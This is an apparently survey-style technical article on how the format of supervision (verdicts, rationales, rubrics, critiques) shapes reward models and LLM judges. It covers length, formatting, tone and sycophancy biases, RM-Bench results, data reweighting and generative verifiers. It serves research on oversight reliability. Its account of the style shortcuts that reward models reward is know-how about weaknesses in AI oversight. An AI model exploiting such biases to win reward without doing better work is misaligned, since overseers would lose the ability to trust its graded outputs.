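# How the Format of Supervision Shapes What an Overseer Model Learns to Do

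## Overseer models and the four formats of supervision

An overseer model is a machine-learning model that judges the outputs of other models. Most overseers are large language models, and researchers call them reward models, judges, verifiers or critics depending on the job. A scalar reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns only a number. A generative judge writes text before or after its decision. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, also lists hybrids that output both a score and a written assessment. All of them learn from recorded judgments by people or stronger models. A recorded judgment may be a single letter naming the better response or a page of criticism, and its form limits what an overseer can learn from it.

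Much of this work happens inside reinforcement learning, a training method that uses rewards to make a model's successful attempts more likely. The model being trained, called the policy model, writes responses, and the overseer supplies the reward. There are too many responses for humans to judge. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained one language model to write short stories and another to plan research experiments. Training directly on expert scores took up to roughly 100,000 scored samples, so a stronger language model had to stand in for the human expert. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, describes the same arrangement in a full-scale training run. A judge compares each response with a fixed reference response and outputs its confidence that the new one wins, and a formula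 converts that confidence into the reward.

An overseer can also pick the best of several finished answers without changing the model that wrote them. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) applies such an overseer to software agents, where early stopping cut the computation spent on extra attempts by 83%. Overseers also help people check work that they cannot easily check alone. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) tested whether model-written critiques help human evaluators, and *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) applied the idea to model-written code. By October 2025, an automated code reviewer at OpenAI was handling more than 100,000 outside code changes a day.

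An overseer that does one of these jobs well may do another badly. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, who built that reviewer, tolerate false alarms in a training-time reward model because they want it to catch as many mistakes as possible. But human programmers soon switch off a reviewer that raises false alarms. Accuracy is also an unreliable measure of usefulness. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), finer-grained ratings often improved the models trained on them but did not consistently make the judgments more accurate.

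### One pair of summaries, four records

Suppose a user asks for a summary, under 50 words long, of an article about a bridge that closed on 3 March. Response A is accurate and has 48 words. Response B is fluent, but it has 70 words and gives the closing date as 13 March. The prompt, the two responses and a label marking the better one form a preference pair. An annotator who prefers A can record that judgment in four formats.

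| Format | The record for this pair |
|---|---|
| Verdict | A is better. |
| Rationale | A is better. It keeps under 50 words and gets the facts right, while B runs to 70 words and has the wrong date. B reads more smoothly, but that does not outweigh two failures. |
| Rubric, with marks | Under 50 words: A yes, B no. Every date matches the article: A yes, B no. Reports the closure: A yes, B yes. Reads smoothly: A yes, B yes. |
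| Critique | On B: the bridge closed on 3 March, not 13 March. Cut at least 21 words. On A: nothing to correct. |

A verdict contains only the final decision. It can name a winner, as here, give a score, or mark a single response correct or incorrect. Scalar reward models usually learn only from which response won, using a method that *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, gives the probability that A beats B as σ(r_A − r_B), where r_A and r_B are the two scores and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability. If the model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, the difference of 0.8 gives a probability of 0.69 and a loss of 0.37, and the next update pushes the scores further apart. The calculation doesn't include the date or the word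 limit. Any feature that separates A from B can lower the loss, so the model can learn shortcuts, which are features such as length that predict the label but aren't what makes a response better.

A rationale is a written statement of the reasons for a verdict. The one in the table gives both of B's failures, a point in B's favor, and the reason that point is not decisive. It is the only record there that weighs one consideration against another in words.

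A rubric is a list of explicit criteria against which someone checks a response. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, require that the criteria be written out, organised, separable and open to independent checking. The example uses what they call atomic criteria, each answered yes or no; an analytic rubric would instead grade accuracy, concision and style on scales. To turn the marks into a score, *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) takes a weighted average, dividing the total weight of the satisfied criteria by the total weight of all the criteria. With equal weights, A scores 1 and B scores 0.5. With weights of 3, 3, 2 and 1, in the order of the table, B drops to 0.33. Someone therefore has to decide how much each criterion matters, as well as which criteria to list.

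A critique is free-form text about what is right or wrong in a response, written for someone to use. It need not contain a verdict. The writer of B could act on the critique above without knowing that A existed.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning

An overseer that writes text can learn from such a record in two ways. The first is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the record. The model receives the prompt and both responses, and training makes each successive token (a word or piece of a word) in the reference text more probable. *CriticGen* (2026) uses only this method, training its evaluator to reproduce a teacher model's score, reasons and rewritten answer, field by field. In plain imitation, the loss weights every token equally, even though only the opening "A" of the table's 35-word rationale picks the winner.

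In reinforcement learning, the overseer learns from judgments it writes itself, without text to copy. It usually writes several judgments for the same pair, and a check gives each one a reward. Training then raises the probability of judgments that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of those that scored below it. Suppose a judge writes eight judgments of the two summaries, and five choose A, the correct winner. If correct judgments get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, the average is 0.625. The five correct judgments are each 0.375 above the average, and the three wrong ones are each 0.625 below it. If all eight had chosen A, every reward would equal the average, and the pair would provide no training signal.

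Many projects combine imitation with reinforcement learning. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, first had their judge imitate 20,000 structured evaluations by a much larger model, then trained it with reinforcement learning on 5,000 pairs. They selected the pairs by difficulty, keeping only those that the judge got right in two to six of eight attempts.

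### What the overseer writes and what training grades

The reward often covers very little of what the overseer wrote. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two rewards. The usual one gives a judgment 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if not. The paper's alternative gives 1 only if the verdict is right and a meta-judge, a model that grades another judge's reasons, also finds that the reasons match a reference rationale.

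Three judgments of the summaries show how the usual reward differs from the stricter one. The first picks A because B is too long and misdates the closure, the second picks A because its tone is friendlier, and the third picks B for its extra detail. The usual reward gives them 1, 1 and 0, and the stricter one gives them 1, 0 and 0. All three judgments contain reasoning, and the second looks just as much like an explanation as the first, but only the stricter reward scores those two differently.

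In verdict-only supervision, training compares only the overseer's verdict with a label. This is common even among overseers that write at length. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), the overseer writes a rubric and a chain of reasoning, but the basic reward depends on whether it names the right winner. The reasoning judges in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) also earn an accuracy reward of 1 for a correct verdict. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), annotators explained their privacy judgments in free text, and the trained judge writes a short line of reasoning, but it learns only from the annotators' preferences and their yes-or-no labels for leaked information.

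Rubric judges can have the same gap. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewards its judge for the credit it assigns to each criterion and for the values it extracts from a response. This is far more supervision than a label that only names the winner, but it deliberately leaves the judge's reasoning fields unsupervised. According to Chen, Zhao and colleagues, a final label supervises only the last of three decisions: which criteria matter, how the responses compare on each, and how the comparisons add up.

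Training still affects text that isn't graded. Reinforcement learning adjusts the probability of the whole judgment, so reasoning that tends to lead to right verdicts becomes more common too. This is the best argument for grading only the verdict, and it may be enough where only sound reasoning reaches the right answer. But when the task is to pick the better of two summaries, unsound reasoning picks the right one half the time by luck. Imitation, by contrast, grades every word, but only for resemblance to the reference text, so a model can reproduce the phrases of a good rationale without having compared the date with the article.

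The same record can therefore produce quite different overseers. Ye and Benton trained one overseer on a stronger model's complete written assessments and another on the same volume of data with the scores alone. Each time they refreshed the score-only overseer and used it to train a story-writing model, the stories began to get worse by the stronger model's standard within 200 steps. The overseer trained on the full text held up much better. The comparison is not perfectly clean, because the score-only overseer also produced a number instead of written output.

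### What the records cost

Bare verdicts are cheap to collect. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project on reward-model data, annotators spent between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each preference pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair.

Estimates of how much time collecting reasons adds differ widely. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) had 32 trained annotators choose between chatbot responses, then watch a replay of their session and talk through each decision. Collecting the spoken reasons took roughly five times as long per item as the first stage, in which software logged the annotators' clicks while they chose. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) found that annotators who highlighted passages and ticked boxes for what they liked or disliked needed 455 seconds a pair, only 9% more than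 the 419 seconds for a plain choice. The procedures explain much of the gap. He and colleagues collected reasons in a second pass, after the annotators had chosen, while CH-Wang and colleagues collected them during a slow first reading of two long responses. Ticking a box also takes less effort than giving an argued paragraph. A typed rationale like the one for the summaries probably adds an amount of time somewhere between the two.

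Expert-written rubrics cost even more. Clinicians in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) averaged 17.7 minutes per accepted rubric, or about $29.50 at $100 an hour, while a language model wrote one for $0.02. For *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, three experts worked in turn on each of 872 instances, which cost about $154,000 in total, or $177 per instance, including reference answers. Unlike a verdict, a rubric can be reused for every later response to the same prompt. The best figure for critiques is an old one from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, where each additional critique was associated with about one more minute of an evaluator's time.

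These prices explain why large models write so many of the reasons used in training. Chen, Zhao and colleagues had a large model annotate about 109,000 pairs. Lai and colleagues used another to write reference rationales. When a dataset had only labels, they gave the model the correct label and asked it for reasons to support that label. This is quick, but the model's reasons, though plausible, may differ from the original annotator's.

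| Overseer | What it outputs | What training grades | Human cost of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | A number per response | Whether the better response scores higher | $0.10–0.70 per pair |
| Judge rewarded for its verdict | Reasoning and a verdict | The verdict | As above |
| Judge that imitates rationales | Reasoning and a verdict | Every word, against a reference text | A verdict, plus 9% to roughly five times as much time again |
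| Judge rewarded for verdict and reasons | Reasoning and a verdict | The verdict, and the match with reference reasons | As for imitation; the meta-judge adds computing time |
| Rubric judge | A mark per criterion, often with reasons | The marks | About $29.50 per clinician-written rubric |
| Critic trained by imitation | A free-form critique | Every word, against a reference critique | About a minute per additional critique |

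Whether the more expensive records are worth collecting depends on two questions. The first is whether bare verdicts teach shortcuts. An overseer that has seen many pairs like A and B could come to prefer whatever is shorter. Its label accuracy, the share of its verdicts that match the reference, would look fine until it had to compare a short wrong summary with a long correct one. The second is whether reasons make an overseer faithful or only persuasive. Stated reasons are faithful to the degree that they produced the verdict, and persuasive if they lead a reader to accept it, whether or not it is right. For example, a judge that picks B and praises its richer detail may well convince a user who never opens the article.

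## Verdict-only labels and the shortcuts they permit

Written out for a prompt x with a chosen and a rejected response, the Bradley-Terry loss is

−log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected)),

and training lowers its average over all the preference pairs.

Each update, or gradient step, raises the chosen response's score relative to the other's, with a strength equal to the probability that the model still gives to the wrong order. If the chosen response leads by 0.8, as summary A did, that probability is 0.31. If it leads by 4, the probability is 0.02, and the pair has almost no further effect. If it trails by 2, the probability is 0.88. Because one set of weights scores every response, each step also changes the scores of other texts that resemble these two, and the label does not specify which resemblance matters.

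Suppose one scoring rule counts words and another compares every date with the source article. If both produce the same score gaps on the training pairs, they have the same loss. If both score the same response higher in every pair but by different gaps, their losses can differ only because their confidence differs. If both score the correct response higher in every pair, multiplying either rule's scores by a large enough number brings its loss arbitrarily close to zero. The training pairs then give no reason to prefer the rule that checks dates, and the model is likely to learn whichever rule is easier to compute. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) calls this causal ambiguity and describes how the model falls back on patterns in similar pairs and in the dataset as a whole.

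### A worked example: length in 1,000 pairs

If the longer response is the better one in 800 of 1,000 preference pairs, a rule that always prefers the longer response gets 80% of them right. On a test set where the longer response is better in only 20% of pairs, the same rule scores 20%, far worse than a coin toss. Testing on held-out pairs from the original source would not reveal this weakness, because the rule would score about 80% there too.

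A model that prefers the longer response minimizes its training loss by scoring that response ln 4, or about 1.39, above the shorter one, which corresponds to a probability of 0.8. Its average training loss is then 0.50, compared with 0.69 for a model that scores every response the same. On the test set, its loss rises to 1.33.

We can compare the length rule with careful checking that finds the better response 90% of the time, whatever its length. The 1,000 training pairs divide as follows.

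| | Length rule right | Length rule wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Checking right | 720 | 180 |
| Checking wrong | 80 | 20 |

The two methods give the same verdict on 740 pairs, so those pairs don't help in choosing between them. Of the rest, 180 favor checking and 80 favor length. Checking therefore has a net advantage of only 100 pairs in 1,000, although it would score 90% on the test set and length would score 20%. If checking were right only 80% of the time, it would have no advantage, because 160 pairs would favor each method.

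A real model can also combine the two cues. If their errors are independent, the loss is lowest when each cue is weighted by the natural logarithm of its odds of being right. Length gets a weight of 1.39. Checking that is right 90% of the time gets ln 9, or 2.20, so it decides the verdict when the two cues disagree. Checking that is right 75% of the time gets only ln 3, or 1.10, so length decides every disagreement. These weights are the best possible fit to the data, so even a million more pairs from the same source would not change them. The strength of the shortcut depends on how well length predicts the label in the pairs and how well the model can judge the content.

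Real preference data are less lopsided than this. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which annotators chose the longer response in 56–63% of pairs across open datasets. Models trained on such data still assign rewards that correlate strongly with length. This may be partly because a verdict depends only on which response scores higher, and not on the size of the gap. If annotators prefer the longer response 60% of the time and the model has no other usable cue, it scores the longer response slightly higher in every pair, so its verdicts favor the longer response 100% of the time.

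A small share of mislabeled pairs can teach a reward model to favor formatting. In an experiment from *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), 0.7% of the training pairs contained two responses with identical text, one of them in bold type and labeled as better. Another 1.4% gave lists the same false advantage. A standard Bradley-Terry model trained on the mixture preferred bold responses 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%. Because the text in each bold pair was identical, the model could reduce its loss on those pairs only by using the formatting, and presumably little in the rest of the data discouraged this.

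### Measuring style bias with RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) separates style from correctness. Earlier benchmarks often paired an answer from a strong model with one from a weak model, so a reward model could succeed by recognizing the strong model's style. *RM-Bench* instead uses GPT-4o to write both responses in almost every category and ensures that the rejected one contains an error. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", which is false, and 4.66 to a longer version of the false sentence.

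Each response in the benchmark comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting (such as headings, bold type and lists). Pairing each style of the correct response with each style of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The correct response has the richer style in the Easy comparisons, the styles match in the Normal ones, and the wrong response has the richer style in the Hard ones. A model that judged only content would score about the same on all three, while one that always chose the longer response would score close to 100% on Easy and close to zero on Hard. The model with the best average among the nearly 40 reward models tested in 2024 scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard.

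Wang and colleagues found the same pattern two years later. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on about 75,000 preference pairs from Skywork's earlier, much smaller dataset, and it scored 87.6% on Easy, 70.6% with matched styles and 42.4% on Hard. The gap between Easy and Hard was small where the model could recognize the right answer. On harmful requests, where it should prefer a refusal, it scored 99.1% on Easy and 96.9% on Hard. On code, it could barely tell right from wrong when the styles matched (52.2%), and it scored 73.0% on Easy and 29.1% on Hard. These results are roughly what the arithmetic above predicts. Chat fits less well, because the model scored 73.2% with matched styles but only 29.9% on Hard. The styles differ far more in chat than in code, with concise chat answers averaging 40 tokens and detailed ones more than 350.

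These styles may be artificial, since a language model rewrote the responses to fit them. *BiasReducer* (2026) adds a test built from real votes. In each pair, people preferred the shorter response, and the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much Markdown. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) extends the list of suspected shortcuts by counting paragraph breaks, bold markers and exclamation marks, as in "Sure!".

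Tone can also affect how reward models judge answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent reward models and an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model. When correct answers began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" and wrong answers were stated plainly, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. In another test, the user's message suggested a wrong answer, and the reward models favored that answer in 24% to 63% of cases. For each model, the test included only questions whose answers it had ranked correctly without the suggestion, so ignorance of the answer can't explain the result.

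These biases can carry over from reward models to the policy models trained with them. Liu and colleagues found that reward models with higher Hard accuracy in chat produced policy models whose benchmark results depended less on style. They compared only four reward models, so the result suggests the direction of the effect but little else.

### Judges fine-tuned on labels

Generative judges fine-tuned on evaluation data show similar failures. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, tested four such judges on LLMBar, whose adversarial pairs contain a correct response and a wrong one that is more fluent or detailed. The judges' accuracy ranged from 17% to 47%, below chance, while GPT-4 scored between 64% and 77%. The same judges had matched or beaten GPT-4 on test sets that resembled their training data.

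Huang and colleagues then trained three evaluators on the same data: a 7-billion-parameter model that wrote its judgment as text, the same model with an output layer that only classified, and a DeBERTa classifier about a twentieth of the size. All three were about equally accurate on most of the test sets. On one test set, agreement between any two evaluators' predictions, measured by F1 score out of 100, was 83 to 85, while agreement between any of them and GPT-4 was only 64 to 65. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had turned the judges into task-specific classifiers. The adversarial results make it hard to believe that the three agreed because they had all learned the task properly. So does another test, in which two of the released judges did no better when the prompt asked specifically about factuality or toxicity than when it asked for a general evaluation.

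Judges can fail to generalize even when they are trained on written explanations as well as verdicts. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on both from a stronger model. On competition math problems, every judge lost accuracy when the responses came from newer, stronger models than those in its training data. Retraining on the stronger responses improved the results, so the narrowness of the original data caused at least part of the loss.

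Style bias also appears in judges that haven't been fine-tuned for judging. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) altered one model's answers and had a general-purpose language model grade them again. Changing one important fact in every answer lowered the benchmark score by 13%, while rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. Developers commonly train general-purpose models on human preferences too, so this result doesn't rule out verdict-only labels as a cause of the bias, but it does mean that an overseer may have some bias before it is trained on any labels for judging.

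### Changing the data and keeping the format

The length shortcut in the worked example is easy to fix. Adding 600 pairs in which the shorter response is better, or counting each of the 200 existing pairs of that kind four times, would make the longer response the better one exactly half the time. The best weight on length would then be zero, with no change to the loss or the label format.

Wang and colleagues tried a more refined version of this on their Gemma model. For each training pair, they estimated how giving it more weight would change the model's loss on the Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons. They then calculated a new weight for every pair with the formula

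ρ_j = 1 + α(χ⁺dμ)_j.

Here χ is the table of estimated effects, and χ⁺ is its pseudo-inverse, which converts a desired effect into the weights that should produce it. The desired change in the three losses is dμ, and α sets the strength of the intervention. They chose dμ = (2, −1, −2) to raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Normal and Hard, then trained a new model with the resulting weights. The table shows percent accuracy before and after the intervention.

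| RM-Bench category | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 → 65.5 | 73.2 → 74.3 | 29.9 → 65.9 |
| Code | 73.0 → 73.2 | 52.2 → 52.9 | 29.1 → 29.4 |
| Math | 88.7 → 77.3 | 60.6 → 58.4 | 21.4 → 35.2 |
| Harmful requests, to refuse | 99.1 → 92.8 | 98.6 → 99.4 | 96.9 → 99.8 |
| Harmless requests, to answer | 96.3 → 52.2 | 92.2 → 75.4 | 74.9 → 89.1 |
| Overall | 87.6 → 73.6 | 70.6 → 69.1 | 42.4 → 56.6 |

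In chat, the gap between Easy and Hard nearly disappeared. Normal accuracy barely changed, so the new weights removed a shortcut without making the model better at recognizing errors. Code results did not change. The target combined all categories, so the method could meet it through the other categories alone. Even removing the shortcut from code entirely would probably have left accuracy there near 53%, the model's score when the styles match.

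The experiment comes close to changing only the data, with two qualifications. About 5% of the pairs received negative weights, and the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs, effectively relabeling almost 4,000 of them. RM-Bench was also both the target and the main test. Accuracy fell from 77.4% to 76.0% on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark that the researchers consulted while choosing their settings.

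The large drop on harmless requests shows that this kind of repair can easily go too far. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal. In those pairs, the longer response was rightly preferred because it answered the question. Whether length is a shortcut therefore depends on the prompt, and reweighting based on length alone did much worse. The weights also worked without recalculation on Gemma models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, and partly on a Llama model. This is good evidence that much of the bias comes from the training pairs rather than from a peculiarity of one network.

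Filtering the training data is another option. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026) discarded 40% of their 80,000 examples before training. They fitted small networks to simple measurements of the text and removed the examples those networks predicted best, expecting these to contain the most superficial patterns. A scalar reward model trained on the remainder still scored 86.7% on Easy and 61.6% on Hard. Filtering can also remove useful information. In the planted-format experiment, removing the biased pairs only partly reduced the preference for bold and lists, and accuracy on the general benchmark RewardBench dropped substantially.

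*Skywork-Reward-V2* makes the strongest case for better data. Its eight scalar models were trained with only the Bradley-Terry loss, on 26 million pairs selected from a pool of 40 million, and the best one led seven benchmarks on its release in 2025. On RM-Bench, an 8-billion-parameter version averaged 82.6%, compared with 64.7% for the earlier Skywork model of the same size. Even the smallest new model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 74.4%. Generative judges with 32 to 70 billion parameters scored between 79.1% and 83.9%.

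Human annotators labeled the first pairs, using search engines to check facts and language models to run code. In each of eight rounds, the researchers trained a reward model, found the human-labeled pairs that the model got wrong or was unsure about, and retrieved similar pairs from the pool. Language models then labeled the new pairs, with comparable human judgments as examples. This procedure is designed to find pairs that the current model is likely to misjudge, so a model that relies on length would keep receiving pairs in which length is misleading.

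But Fein and colleagues tested three of these Skywork models and found that the length bias had reversed. The tests paired a wrong answer to a math problem with a correct one, which was either concise (171 words on average) or padded to 477 words. The older DeBERTa model preferred the correct answer 49.5% of the time when it was concise and 83.7% when it was padded. The four recent models, whose developers had curated the data against verbosity, preferred the correct answer less often when it was padded. One Skywork model fell from 84.9% to 71.0%, and a model from AllenAI from 81.2% to 56.2%.

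Padding may have introduced some real errors, since a fairly small language model wrote the longer versions, but those errors can't account for most of the AllenAI result. When Fein and colleagues removed a direction in the model's internal activations that separated padded answers from concise ones, accuracy on the padded answers rose to 75.5%, while accuracy on the concise ones stayed about the same. The same technique reduced the penalty for expressing uncertainty, but it could not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with their right ones.

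### Format or data?

The immediate cause of shortcuts is mostly the data. With the same loss and nearly the same pairs, a model can have a severe style bias in chat or almost none, depending on how much weight each pair gets. Changing the loss has helped less, at least in one family of models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compared several reward models based on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and every variant with a modified loss had a lower average score than the original. Bare verdicts therefore allow a model to learn shortcuts, but it is unbalanced pairs that teach them.

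The format still matters because a single verdict cannot show that length is irrelevant. With verdict-only labels, someone has to find or write further pairs to rule out each feature that might become a shortcut, without creating the opposite bias. An annotator who writes that summary B has the wrong date supplies the missing information in one sentence, provided that training uses it. Annotators in the Skywork project used such information too, working from a list of desired qualities and a written guideline for each pair, but the project trained its reward models on the verdicts alone. Its results therefore show how well verdicts can work when explicit criteria have shaped them, not that criteria are unnecessary.

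Verdicts also make shortcuts hard to detect. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that correctly preferred one set of advertisements partly because the set's heading promised fewer than 100 characters. The judge didn't count the characters, but its verdict is still scored as correct under label accuracy. A scalar reward model gives no reasons that someone could inspect, so a shortcut becomes visible only when a test happens to include cases where the shortcut favors the worse response.

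None of this shows that a richer format would do better with the same pairs. Lee and colleagues offer a first indication that it might. Their scalar model matched the rankings in data like its training data more closely than a generative judge trained on the same labels did, but it scored 75.7% on RM-Bench, compared with the judge's 81.3%.

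## Judges that write reasoning but are graded on the verdict alone

The generative judge that beat the scalar model on RM-Bench wrote an evaluation of the responses before scoring them, but training rewarded only the ranking its scores produced. This approach grew out of a 2024 method for checking answers to math problems, which is simpler because it judges one answer at a time.

### How a generative verifier works

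Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, treated verification as next-token prediction, the basic task of every language model. The standard verifier at the time was a classifier, a language model with an added output layer that returned the probability that a solution was correct. Zhang and colleagues kept the model's ordinary output instead. After the problem and the solution, they added the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and trained the model to continue with "Yes" or "No". The score is the probability that the model gives to "Yes":

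r(x, y) = p(Yes | x, y, I),

where x is the problem, y is the solution and I is the added question. Training minimizes −log p(Yes) when the solution is correct and −log p(No) when it is wrong. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 and "No" the remaining 0.2, the loss is 0.22 for a correct solution and 1.61 for a wrong one. A classifier that returned 0.8 would have the same losses, so this direct version learns nothing from a label that a classifier could not.

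A second version writes before it answers. The prompt adds "Let's verify step by step", the model works through the solution, and only then does it answer the yes-or-no question. The probability of "Yes" now depends on the text v that the model has just written. Because the model samples that text, another attempt can give another score, so Zhang and colleagues drew K samples and averaged them:

r(x, y) = (1/K) Σ p(Yes | x, y, vᵢ, I).

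If four checks of the same solution give probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the score is their average, 0.3, so the one careless check does little harm. The experiments used 32 samples. Running a classifier repeatedly doesn't help, because it returns the same number every time.

In one test problem, Tim replaces a $60 cable package with Netflix, at $10, and a bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each before a 20% discount. The task is to work out how much he saves. The proposed solution prices the bundle at $8 instead of $16, as if the $10 covered both services. The classifier scored this solution 0.999. The verifier that reasoned before scoring recalculated the price of the bundle and gave the solution an average score of 0.0015.

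Averaging cancels errors that vary from sample to sample, but not errors that recur. In *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judges of agents that operate computers, rerunning a judge on the same input changed 6–9% of its verdicts. Yet a majority vote of the top three judges was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best judge alone, because the judges tended to fail on the same cases. At least one judge in the pool was right in 99% of cases, but voting can't identify which one. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Reason Only When Needed* that voting treats every chain of reasoning as equally valid, and they instead train a small second model to score the chains.

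### What reasoning added to a yes-or-no answer

Zhang and colleagues tested their verifiers by best-of-N selection, in which a fixed model writes N solutions to each problem and the verifier picks the one it scores highest. They measured the share of problems solved this way. With 16 solutions per problem, the reasoning verifier raised that share from 73% to 93.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. With 32, it raised the share from 5% to 45.3% on two word-list puzzles. A verifier trained only on grade-school problems raised it from 28% to 44.6% on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems.

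The lower figure in each pair is for a single answer with no selection, so these gains include what an ordinary classifier would have added. On college-level abstract algebra, the model solved 37.9% of problems without selection, 50.0% with a classifier and 53.5% with the reasoning verifier, so more than three-quarters of the gain came without written reasoning. On elementary math, which was closest to the training problems, reasoning added only half a percentage point to the classifier's result. It helped more on MATH, where the reasoning verifier matched the classifier's best-of-32 result with 6.4 times fewer solutions.

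The direct yes-or-no verifier performed about as well as the classifier or slightly better, as their similar losses would suggest. Performance clearly improved when the model wrote reasoning before answering. Averaging over samples accounted for only some of this improvement, since on college mathematics the reasoning verifier could beat the classifier with a single sample.

This verifier learned by imitating written checks of solutions, rather than from bare labels alone. A program wrote flawless checks for the word puzzles. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the checks for math, and the researchers kept those with correct verdicts. They considered this filter too weak on its own, because a guess between "Yes" and "No" is right half the time, so they also showed Gemini a reference solution while it wrote. Verifiers trained on the resulting text performed significantly better, so the verdict filter alone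 had let through reasoning that was worse to learn from.

### One reward for the whole transcript

Later judges mostly replace the filter with reinforcement learning. The judge in *JURIST* (2026) reasons about two candidate programs and picks one. Running the programs against test cases shows whether it picked correctly, so training needs no examples of good reasoning. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge of chatbot responses with the usual reward for a correct verdict, plus terms for the output format and the stated strength of the preference.

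The accuracy reward depends only on the verdict, so every correct verdict earns the same reward regardless of the reasoning behind it. Reinforcement learning applies that one reward to hundreds of tokens, with no basis for treating them differently. When the verdict is correct, the words that identify the decisive error get the same credit as a misread date or an irrelevant remark about tone. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that the judge gets no direct supervision where it chooses and weighs its criteria. This holds even if an annotator has recorded the decisive criterion, because the reward doesn't use that record.

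In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a verifier reaches the right verdict with partly false reasoning. Carol spends four hours writing a song, two hours recording it and 90 minutes editing it, and the question asks what share of the time she spent editing. The proposed solution divides 90 minutes by 7.5 hours and answers 12%. The verifier identifies the mixed units, gives the correct figure of 20% and rejects the solution. But it also marks the previous step as incorrect, even though it gets the same total of 7.5 hours as that step. Rewarding the verdict alone would reinforce the false objection along with the true one.

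Grading only the verdict encourages sound reasoning more strongly when guessing is harder, as when a judge must pick one response out of five instead of two. But even then, a judge can be rewarded when its reasoning contains false statements, uses different criteria from the annotator's, or doesn't support the verdict, so the reasoning can get worse while the verdicts improve. If a judge has in effect settled on its verdict before writing, any text that leaves the verdict unchanged gets the same reward.

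### The same labels with and without reasoning

Lee and colleagues trained several overseers from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 43,000 sets of ranked responses. They measured agreement with the reference rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for an identical order, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for a reversed one. When there are no ties, a τ of 0.7 means the overseer orders 85% of pairs the same way as the reference.

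LatentRM combines a generative model, which writes an evaluation, with a scalar model, which reads the evaluation and produces the final scores. The generative model's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the scalar model gives to the correct ranking. An evaluation that leads to a probability of 90% receives −0.11, while one that leads to 60% receives −0.51. Correct verdicts can therefore receive different rewards, but the signal still comes only from the ranking. In a simpler hybrid, the generative model's reward depends on the scores it writes itself, and the scalar model trains separately on the rankings.

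| Overseer | τ on data like the training data | RM-Bench, average | RM-Bench, Hard | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 0.718 | 75.7% | 61.6% | 65.8% |
| Generative judge, before reinforcement learning | 0.534 | 77.8% | 66.7% | 67.2% |
| Generative judge, after reinforcement learning | 0.611 | 81.3% | 75.9% | 64.0% |
| Simpler hybrid | 0.756 | 81.7% | 80.1% | 71.9% |
| LatentRM | 0.759 | 82.8% | 81.3% | 72.1% |

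The generative judge's weakness on data like the training data may come partly from having to write its score, between 0 and 10, as text. The hybrids, which also write an evaluation but produce their final scores as numbers instead of text, did best.

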